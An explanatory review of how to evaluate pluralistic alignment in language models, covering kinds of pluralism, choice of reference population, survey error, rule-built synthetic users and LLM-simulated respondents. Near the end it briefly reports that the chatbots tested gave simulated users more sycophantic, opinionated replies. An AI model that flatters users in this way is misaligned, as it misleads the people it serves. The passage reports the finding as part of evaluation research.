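# Building evaluations of pluralistic alignment that reflect real human value diversity

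## What a test of pluralistic alignment has to show

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making an AI system serve or represent people whose values and preferences differ, not only an average person. It is a branch of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and usually test it by comparing a model's answers with those that a group of people gives or prefers.

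*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a message that any chatbot might receive: "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it. Others want a secular reply about how healing takes time, and may find the religious one presumptuous. High average satisfaction would not show that a model serves both groups, because a model that always gave the secular reply could please most users and fail everyone who wanted the religious one.

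That outcome is likely, given how developers usually train chatbots. Annotators, people hired to judge a model's output, see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any reply a score that predicts how well people will like it. Developers then adjust the language model until its replies score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) describes it as treating conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth. A standard reward model sets the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If 60 of 100 annotators pick the secular reply to the loss prompt, the fitted gap in score is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. That gap still reflects a modest majority,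 but a model tuned hard for reward will give the secular reply nearly every time, even though 40 annotators preferred the other one.

### Three kinds of pluralism

"Serves them all" can mean several things, and whoever builds a test needs to choose one. The standard division into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). An example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows the differences clearly. It asks whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

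Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Together, these answers form the question's Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. On car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic model would present all three positions, and it would need to include the 20% position just as much as the 50% one. If the window is too wide, however, the model produces false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

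Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective. If a resident asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason coherently from that priority. A changed answer is not enough to show this, because a model can respond to a label like "conservative" or "Brazilian" with a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite such caricatures.

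Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as the population does. A model asked the streets question many times should choose the three positions about 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Researchers want this from a model that pilots a survey or simulates a public. It makes less sense for a chatbot, since each user gets one position at random, and Sorensen and colleagues themselves doubt that it suits controlled settings such as customer support. Matching the population also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

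Success at one of these is poor evidence for the others. A model that lists all three positions in every reply passes an Overton test but never commits to one answer, so there are no answer frequencies to measure. A model whose answers match the target frequencies perfectly still shows each user only one view. For the loss prompt, most people would probably want steerability, so that a user who has mentioned their faith gets a reply that draws on it. Without such a cue, an Overton-style reply would offer both kinds of comfort, which may seem odd to someone who is grieving.

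### Whose judgments define success

A claim of pluralistic alignment must specify whose judgments define success, as well as the kind of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani call these people the human reference. They may be a whole population taken together, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion.

Together the two choices fix the estimand, the exact quantity in the population that a test tries to estimate. For distributional pluralism, it is P(answer | question, group), the probability that a member of the group gives a certain answer to a certain question. Compare two claims:

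- The model matches American opinion on car-free streets.
- The model matches the opinions of Americans of all ages on car-free streets.

Matching the answers of the United States as a whole is different from matching the answers of each age group within it. The first requires estimating P(answer | question, United States), while the second requires estimating P(answer | question, United States, age group) for every age group. The national figure is the average of the group figures, weighted by each group's share of the population. Accurate group figures therefore give an accurate national figure, but a model can get the national figure right while getting every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall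 figure of 50% exactly right, but is off by 60 points for each group.

A survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference population can matter. They asked 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries, to choose among four replies to everyday prompts. One was the default reply of Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Whether people choose the default more than half the time therefore depends on which people are counted and how they are weighted. The average is 49% if each country has equal weight, but roughly 40% if each person does, because India has about two-thirds of the five countries' inhabitants. Each figure is correct for the population it describes, but readers can't tell which population that is unless the report names it.

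Country can also be the wrong way to group people. On two broad dimensions of values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression, the same survey found wide differences among people within each country but very similar distributions across countries. A test that compared only national averages on these prompts would have missed most of the disagreement. Finer groups contain fewer respondents, however. Splitting 3,000 people by four age bands, two sexes and five regions leaves an average of 75 per group, so the estimate for any one group is rough.

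Some tests have no human reference. In a synthetic split, a rule creates the disagreeing users, for example by labelling one "prefers honesty", so the test does not estimate any real group's answers. Personalisation, which predicts what one known user will like, does involve real people, but success at it does not show that a model covers the range of views in a population.

### From a sample to a population

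A test of pluralistic alignment is partly a survey, because researchers cannot ask everyone, so it uses survey terms. The population is the full set of people that a claim covers, such as all adults living in France. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. Gallup, the polling company, gives the example of all household addresses. Anyone missing from the frame cannot be in the sample.

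In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection (Brick, 2014). An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys or tasks, often for money or rewards. This includes crowdworkers who rate chatbot replies. A quota sample is one that researchers fill, usually from an opt-in panel, until it holds set numbers of particular groups, such as men and women in each age band. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on the traits they cover, but they don't correct the bias in who joined the pool (Bailey and Brick, 2024, *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*). For example, a quota for women over 65 is filled by women who take surveys online, and they may differ from other women over 65 in the very attitudes being studied.

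A weight is a number that sets how much each respondent counts. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of them gets a weight of 2. In a probability sample, the weights start from each respondent's known chance of selection. Those chances are unknown in an opt-in sample, so when Pew Research Center weighted both kinds of sample, it gave every opt-in respondent a starting weight of 1 and then adjusted all the samples to population benchmarks. The opt-in samples were still less accurate after this adjustment. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for opt-in samples and 2.6 points for panels recruited by random sampling, measured against 28 benchmarks from high-quality government sources.

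"Probability sample" describes how researchers choose whom to contact, but most of those people may never reply. Some prominent political polls get answers from only 1% or 2%. Bailey argues, in his half of Bailey and Brick, that such surveys are no longer random samples in any strict sense, though random contact still limits the damage from nonresponse. The term is best read as a claim that a sample is partly protected from that damage.

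### Who is asked, and what they are asked

Survey methodologists divide the errors in an estimate into two kinds. Errors of representation concern who is asked. They arise when the sampling frame leaves people out, when people decline to take part, when a sample differs from the population by chance, or when weighting corrects badly. Errors of measurement concern what people are asked, and make their answers differ from what the researcher wanted to know. Robert Groves and others developed this scheme for surveys. *TED-On* (2019) applies it to data from online platforms, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to the human data used in AI alignment.

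This section separates the two kinds of error because fixing one does not fix the other. Imagine a flawless probability sample of adults, each of whom sees the loss prompt with four secular replies. They all choose a secular reply, because nobody can pick an answer missing from the candidate set (the answers on offer), and the data show perfect agreement. Ordinary practice is close to this. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies from each of 21 models and found that in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or towards security over self-expression. A test can just as easily fail the other way, by showing a varied set of replies to a few hundred raters who all think alike.

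Bad measurement can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot based on whatever the wording brings to mind. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Suppose one rater in five has no view and chooses at random between replies A and B, while everyone else prefers A. The data will show a 90–10 split, and a test of distributional pluralism will reward a model for giving reply B a tenth of the time, even though nobody prefers it.

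Asking the same people the same question again catches some of this, because random clicks do not repeat. It misses another problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both answer consistently, but their ratings of a reply to a grieving user will differ even if they agree about what that user needs. This disagreement calls for a clearer question, whereas a real conflict of values would call for a pluralistic model.

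### What people prefer and what a model should do

Even a test free of all these errors would only describe people's choices. David Hume observed that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be, and *The Specification Trap (2025)* applies this to preference data. If 60% chose the secular reply, concluding that the model should give it requires a further premise, such as that majorities should decide, and more data will not supply that premise.

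The premise can change which reply wins, even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose that 60% of users rate the secular reply 9 out of 10 and the spiritual one 2, that the other 40% do the opposite, and that everyone rates a blended reply 6. The secular reply has the best average, 6.2 against 6.0 for the blend and 4.8 for the spiritual reply. But if we judge each reply by its least satisfied user, the blend wins with 6 against 2 for each of the others. Sorensen and colleagues present both rules as ends of one family of welfare functions, in which a parameter α sets how much inequality counts against an option. At α = 0 the function is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the score of the worst-off person. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and the blend already leads the secular reply by 6 to about 4.9. A survey can settle α only if we have already decided that people should vote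 on it, which is another premise of the same kind.

Some authors would go further and restrict what preferences may decide. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but argues that the approval of a pool of raters does not amount to justice, since people can be prejudiced or uninformed. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with pluralism only above it. The proposal is attractive, and most developers probably accept some version of it, but it shifts part of the disagreement to where the floor lies. For example, a model can wish a mourner strength from their faith without asserting anything that anyone considers false, but people would disagree about whether telling the mourner that their mother is in heaven is a comfort, a plain truth or a breach of honesty.

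The descriptive work is still necessary. A company that says its model reflects the views of Indian adults has made a factual claim, and if the numbers are wrong, no theory of justice can make that claim true. But even the design of a test involves value judgments. The definition of Overton pluralism contains the word "reasonable", and Sorensen and colleagues allow top-down restrictions on what falls inside the window, for example on safety grounds. Choosing which people to compare the model with is also a value judgment. A survey can estimate what Indian adults prefer, but it cannot establish that they are the people who ought to count, rather than the chatbot's subscribers or everyone its answers affect. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that settling this question quietly may give some people, through the rules built into an AI system, an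 authority over others that nobody has justified.

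## Test sets whose disagreeing users are constructed by rule

Constructing users by rule, as in a synthetic split, is much cheaper than asking real people. A rule can label any number of replies, and the researcher knows the right answer for every user.

Most of these tests evaluate reward models. An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score whoever the user is. A personalised one also receives information about the user, such as a few of their earlier choices. Each model scores pairs of replies, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the user's preferred reply higher.

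### From a scoring rule to a pair of users

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built two test sets that illustrate the procedure. They needed users who disagree with one another to test their method, variational preference learning. The method turns a few of a user's choices into a numerical summary of that user, then uses the summary to score new replies.

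Their simpler set is called Pets. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. The two simulated users both rank birds first and rabbits last, but they disagree on whether dogs or cats come second. To make a test item, the researchers draw one sentence about each of two animals and mark the one about the user's higher-ranked animal as preferred. The users disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals.

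UltraFeedback-P looks more like real chatbot use. It starts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of replies that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In the two-user version, one user always prefers the more helpful reply and the other the more honest one. If reply A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and reply B scores 4 and 5, the first user picks A and the second picks B. The researchers then remove every pair on which the two users agree or a tie leaves them undecided, keeping about 4,000 of 64,000 pairs. A four-user version has one user for each of the four qualities and drops the pairs on which all four users agree, which leaves about 7,500 pairs per user.

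Poddar and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on top of GPT-2, a small older language model, with these results:

| Test set | Blind reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all six match-ups | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Much of the 25-point gap in the third row comes from how the test set was made, as the arithmetic below shows. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that ordinary reward models fail diverse users.

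### Larger simulated populations

Two users are very few, and Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted a way to simulate thousands. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected replies to each from eight strong language models, and scored all the replies with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1. User i's score for reply y to prompt x is the weighted sum

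R_i(x, y) = w_1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 · RM_10(x, y),

where each RM is one of the ten reward models and the weights belong to user i. To see how this produces disagreement, take just two reward models. One scores replies A and B at 0.9 and 0.5, and the other scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers A, by 0.69 to 0.59. A user with the weights reversed prefers B, by 0.71 to 0.41.

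The weights are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating shares that add up to 1. A single setting, α, controls how much the users differ. At a very small α, each user follows one reward model almost entirely, so the population splits into ten groups. At a large α, everyone has similar weights and tastes. With the small values that Zollo and colleagues chose, the most popular of the eight replies won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When they had a model judge the replies as described personas, that figure was nearly 90%. They count the extra diversity as an advantage, which it is for stress-testing an algorithm. But no person voted on these replies, so we can't tell which figure is closer to how real people would vote.

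Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) tested *PAL*, a method that treats each user as a blend of a few typical users, on several constructed datasets. In the most abstract one, users and items are points in a space, and each user prefers whichever item is closer. Another has 10,000 users for each interest, such as art or mathematics, and each user answers yes only to the statements listed under their one interest. A third adds colour filters to pairs of computer-generated images, and two groups of users have different preferences for the filters. With the most filtering, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a blind model predicted 75.4%.

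The practice is still common. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, spread 10,000 simulated users evenly over the preference groups of UltraFeedback-P. *MoPLEx* (2026) treats UltraFeedback's four qualities as four clusters of users and again keeps only the prompts on which the clusters rank the replies differently, leaving 3,612 for training. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, had a language model write replies at elementary or PhD level and replies that were humorous or serious, then created 40 users in four equal groups, one for each combination of preferences.

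A newer design applies the rule to the replies instead of the users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the particular user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one reply that meets those criteria and another that deliberately avoids them. Human annotators rated the first kind of reply at about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second at about 1.5. Each pair belongs to one user, and nobody else wants the rejected reply. A general-purpose model that received no information about the user still scored 75.9% in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute such scores to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Annotators also rated the rejected replies somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 or more), which may have made some of them easier to identify. The benchmark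 tests whether a model can recognise a reply that suits a particular user, but not how it handles two users who want opposite things.

### What filtering does to the score

The blind model scores 50% on the two-user UltraFeedback-P because, after filtering, the two users prefer opposite replies in every pair. A model that doesn't know which user it is serving has to favour the same reply for both, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. Even the best possible blind reward model would score 50%, the same as random guessing. When Poddar and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to the much larger Llama 2, the blind model scored 47.2%.

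The same happens with Kim's set. Before any tuning to individual users, one shared model averaged about 50% accuracy, which Kim describes as consistent with the groups being designed to conflict. But the model was right more than 60% of the time for the two groups that like humour and less than 40% of the time for the two that don't.

Most real use includes many pairs on which people agree, and these dilute the gain. Let d be the share of pairs on which users disagree. Suppose that both models have accuracy a on the agreed pairs, and that on the disputed ones the blind model has accuracy b and the personalised model c. Then

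blind score = (1 − d)·a + d·b

personalised score = (1 − d)·a + d·c

and the gain is d·(c − b). Take two equal groups that disagree on 20% of pairs, and let both models predict the agreed pairs perfectly. With b = 50% and c = 75%, the blind model scores 80 + 10 = 90% and the personalised one 80 + 15 = 95%. The 25-point gain has shrunk to 5. Five points still halve the number of errors, so the improvement may well be worth having. But a developer who wants to know how much users would benefit needs an estimate of d, and filtering sets d to 100%.

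The Pets results show this dilution. On dogs against cats, the blind model trails by 37 points. If it gets the other five match-ups right, it should score about (5 + 0.633)/6, or 94%, over all six. It scored 94.9%, only 5 points behind. For UltraFeedback-P, a 25-point gain on 4,000 pairs means about 1,000 more correct predictions, or 1.6 points over the original 64,000 pairs. Excluding ties, which have no right answer, would make that gain somewhat larger. When Poddar and colleagues kept only the user who prefers honesty, so that d was zero, the two models scored 77.0% and 77.2%.

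Choi and colleagues' version of the two-user set includes agreed pairs, which provides a further check. Their blind model scored 74.5% on those pairs, 49.9% on the disputed pairs and 61.8% overall, so just over half of the pairs were disputed. Their own method reached 63.8%. A model with full knowledge of each user's group reached only 64.5%, so personalisation could add at most about 3 points. This gain was small partly because the agreed pairs diluted it. The informed model also did poorly on the disputed pairs, getting only about 55% of them right if it matched the blind model on the agreed ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small to pick up subtle differences between replies.

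Group sizes matter as much as the filtering. If 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to the other, a blind model can side with the majority and score 90% on disputed pairs, instead of the 50% it would score with equal groups. If 20% of pairs are disputed and both models get the rest right, the blind model scores 98% overall, while a personalised model that is right on 75% of disputed pairs for everyone scores 95%. The personalised model looks worse, even though the blind model is wrong for the minority on every disputed pair. Poddar and colleagues say their blind model could beat chance on Pets because the groups were imbalanced. Equal groups are a convenient default, but of all two-group splits they give the lowest ceiling on a blind model's score.

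### How much disagreement is realistic

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets used to test personalisation. P-SOUPS is a synthetic set whose users have opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The set from PersonalLLM uses eight reward models in place of human users. Only TL;DR contains human judgments. Paid annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had labelled the most.

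| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any user dissents | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% dissent from the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often the majority's choice matches a given user's | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

The synthetic sets differ from each other as much as from the human one. Users in P-SOUPS disagree almost totally, which Dong and colleagues call an artefact of the set's deliberate construction. Users in PersonalLLM also disagree often, but usually only one or two of the eight dissent, and one user sides with the majority only a third of the time.

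These percentages are not quite comparable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who dissents. If each user independently departed from the usual choice on 10% of pairs, a group of five would have at least one dissenter on 41% of pairs, and a group of eight would have at least one on 57%.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between what a blind model can achieve and how consistent each person is. They doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. If we read that loosely as the share of choices a person would repeat, the room on TL;DR is only about 3 to 9 points, since the majority's choice already matches 81% to 87% of each annotator's choices. On P-SOUPS, where users are perfectly consistent, it is 41 to 49 points. As expected, personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, while nearly all the methods performed alike on TL;DR. Tuning a reward model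 to individual users also made it worse at judging safety and reasoning on the two synthetic sets, but had little effect on TL;DR.

TL;DR should not be the standard measure of real disagreement, however. Chen and colleagues note that its creators gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the creators often enough. In Pick-a-Pic, the image dataset Chen and colleagues used for their colour-filter experiment, different annotators disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs, or 5.6%, and they again suspect the rubric. On TL;DR, allowing for five typical users instead of one raised PAL's accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%, whereas it had a 20-point lead on the filtered images. Either people disagree much less about summaries than simulated users do about colours, or the instructions suppressed the disagreement. But some of the disagreement in TL;DR is surely carelessness, and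 without repeated questions nobody can tell how much. The 49% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often people's preferences conflict.

### What the rules leave out

A population constructed by rule provides no information about how common each view is among real people. In UltraFeedback-P, half of the users care about honesty because the designers gave two rules equal weight. In PersonalLLM, the mix depends on α and on which ten reward models the researchers selected. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated population with survey answers from real demographic groups, and it matched them about as well as older language models did, or slightly better. That is a useful sanity check, but a broad resemblance in survey opinions is weak evidence of which of eight chatbot replies people would choose.

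The rules also miss how values go together. The honest user in UltraFeedback-P gives helpfulness no weight, whereas someone grieving a parent presumably wants a reply that is honest, kind and useful, and will trade these off differently from one message to the next. In Kim's four groups, a taste for humour is unrelated to a taste for simple language, because each combination has ten users. Among real people, some combinations are probably common and others rare. A method that guesses one taste from another could benefit from such patterns or be misled by them, but a test set with equal numbers of users in each combination can't show either effect.

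Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike the annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues studied. Poddar and colleagues tried to allow for this by reversing some of the choices from which their model learns about a user. The model still beat the blind model when a quarter of the choices were reversed, but only matched it when half were, because the choices then carried no information. This robustness test is sensible, but it covers only random errors and not preferences that vary by topic, such as those of a person who likes detailed answers about medicine and short ones about cooking.

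Finally, members of a simulated group often have identical preferences. The 10,000 users in Choi and colleagues' two-group set follow only two rules, with 5,000 users for each. Users who follow the same rule differ only in which few pairs they label. The paper's method worked about as well for 100 new users as for those in its training data, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because every new user followed the same rule as thousands of training users. PersonalLLM's continuous weights avoid this problem, as do the versions of PAL's data in which users are blends of several types.

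### What constructed users are good for

Researchers who build these sets mostly acknowledge the sets' limits. Zollo and colleagues disclaim any "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior", and Poddar and colleagues say a key limitation is that realistic data from diverse users "do not yet exist at scale". The lack of data was a fair defence in 2024, but it is weaker now that Zhang and colleagues have completed their five-country survey, though a large survey with a few answers per person still can't replace thousands of choices from one user.

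The better defence of constructed users is that their true groups are known. Kim sorted the 40 users automatically into three, four or five clusters. With four, the procedure recovered the true groups exactly; with three it merged some of them, and with five it split some. Chen and colleagues found that PAL approached 100% accuracy on the users with single interests once it could represent as many types as the data contained. With human raters the true groups are unknown, so a failure could be due to the algorithm, too little data or the absence of any groups to find. A method that can't separate constructed dog lovers from constructed cat lovers is unlikely to do better with real people.

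Zollo and colleagues go further and compare their benchmark to ImageNet, the image-recognition test on which progress carried over to practical uses even though telling apart 120 dog breeds is an unrealistic task. But ImageNet consists of photographs of real things, whereas the preferences in their benchmark are simulated. Only human data can show whether progress on simulated preferences carries over to human ones, and so far the evidence is mixed. Kim repeated the synthetic-user experiment with 34 real TL;DR annotators. The main finding, that one shared starting model beat several specialised ones after some tuning to each user, held in both settings. Before that tuning, the specialised models did better than the shared model on the synthetic users but worse on the real annotators.

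*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between chatbot replies, a blind reward model was right 77.9% of the time. Every personalised method, including PAL and variational preference learning, did worse, scoring between 52.8% and 74.3%. Scarce data may explain much of this, because PRISM supplied only about 22 choices per person for training. On TL;DR, which had about 2,100 choices per training annotator, PAL scored 87.0% and the standard blind model 73.7%. Variational preference learning had scored 100% on Pets but scored only 68.7% on TL;DR, so it trailed the blind model on both human datasets.

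## Language models standing in for respondents

Researchers can simulate a respondent by prompting a language model to answer as a described person would, whereas a synthetic split fixes every user's choices by rule. For example, they might describe a 68-year-old retired nurse in Ohio who attends church every week, show the model two replies to the loss prompt, and record which one it picks. Collecting thousands of these answers costs little, and researchers can do it again for each new chatbot they test. It is hard to find out whether real people who fit the description would answer the same way.

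### From a profile to a preference

*PERSONA*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), is an early example. They started from individual records in the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, so that traits such as age, income and occupation would occur in realistic combinations. GPT-4 removed the roughly 8.5% of profiles that contradicted themselves. The researchers then added personality scores, along with values and quirks from a hand-made list, and GPT-4 wrote the remaining details, such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 profiles.

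To get preferences, Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 controversial questions from PRISM, a dataset of real people's chatbot ratings. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a profile, then rewrote its answer to suit one. They assumed that the person described in the profile would always prefer the rewritten answer, so if a real churchgoing nurse would prefer the original, the dataset records the wrong preference. When they had GPT-4 play the person and choose, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had written both answers, so this mostly shows that its choices are consistent with its own rewriting.

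The researchers also had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas. GPT-4's choices mostly agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. People and GPT-4 therefore draw similar conclusions from a persona's description, but both could be relying on the same stereotype. Testing for that requires people who answer as themselves.

### One experiment, with people and with simulations

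Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran such a test. They went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier, and had each of them compare four models without knowing which was which:

- a base model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1;
- a pooled model, which is the base model after tuning on the PRISM ratings of all participants together;
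- an individual model, tuned on the same ratings but with a learned numerical summary of each participant;
- a prompted model, which is an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Each participant completed four rounds of conversation, covering any topic they liked, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, picked the best of four models' replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

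People chose the individual model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the base model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After the full conversations, they rated the individual model 5.8 points above the base model and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Tuning on diverse pooled feedback therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain, and tailoring to the person added only 1.5 points. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings, but not in which model people ranked first. This fits the earlier evidence that personalisation can improve results less for real people than for constructed users.

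Both tuned models wrote longer replies, which people tend to favour. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage than the individual model did. They also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because people who return with the same topics and style reveal something about themselves. The prompted model did worst, at 3.6 points below the base model, largely because its replies were short. Prompting probably works better with larger models than those tested.

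For the simulated half, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their own values and their statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each simulated ranking with the real person's. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. As a ceiling, they used how closely each person's ranking matched the ranking implied by their own ratings.

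| | People | Simulation reading real conversations | Simulation holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | – | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the individual's ranking (tau) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Individual's favourite identified (chance is 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Model in first position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Model in last position ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

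Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.22 means the simulation ordered about 61% of pairs as the person did, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%, compared with 50% by chance. People agreed with themselves on about 79% of pairs.

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because they cover only four models. The simulation that was given real conversations correlated at 0.99 even though it reversed the top two, the tuned models, whose human ratings were 1.5 points apart. The other version ordered those two correctly. Both versions ranked the base model third and the prompted model last, where the gaps in human ratings were about 4 points.

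A simulation can get the overall result right and many individuals wrong because errors about individuals cancel out. Suppose that 60% of people want the secular reply to the loss prompt and 40% want the spiritual one. A simulator that assigns the secular reply to a random 60% gets the split exactly right, but it matches a given person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Longer, more specific and more flattering replies were also about as likely to win with GPT-4o's simulated users as with real ones. These shared tastes may be enough to rank four models, but they don't distinguish one person from another.

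Position bias is another source of error. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, though it still added noise to each individual ranking. If the order had been fixed, the bias could have determined the overall ranking.

When simulating users, GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, whereas only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel–Palestine or UK immigration. Simulated users resembled one another much more than real users did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. They also flattered the chatbot more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy against 1.2 for people. The four models gave simulated users more opinionated and more sycophantic replies than they gave people. A test of pluralism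 with simulated users therefore measures how a chatbot responds to a kind of user who is rare in practice.

### Newer models and richer profiles

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation as a common but fairly basic method, so better models or fuller profiles might close the gap. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested both possibilities on existing data. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from every real and simulated answer, which left each person's difference from the average. Across four datasets, the simulations explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in those differences.

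In one dataset, with 1,728 participants, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 and stayed below 3.5%. Both date from 2025 and stronger models have appeared since, but these results give no sign that general progress alone solves the problem. In a second dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The simulation explained 5.3% of the variation, while 61% was stable between the two rounds, so human inconsistency is not the main obstacle.

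Predictions of people's answers can score high without any information about the individual, which may explain why these figures seem to conflict with well-known successes. Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people, partly from two-hour interviews, and reported that the simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues did not test those simulations, but the ones in their second dataset reached 89% on a similar measure. Giving everyone the average answer reached 92.6%, though this baseline can't replace a survey because it needs real answers from other people.

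In a test of pluralism, such a score can favor a simulator that leaves out the minority view. In the loss-prompt example, a simulator that picks the secular reply for everyone is right 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split at random is right 52% of the time.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of simulators. It had 451 people complete 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, with the help of an AI agent, then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. Each simulator received a single score from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched the results for people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one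 another. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, only slightly above GPT-4o's 71.2, and outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who cooperated more and volunteered more information. The tasks involve little conflict of values, so the study is evidence about how realistic simulated conversations are, not about whose values they represent.

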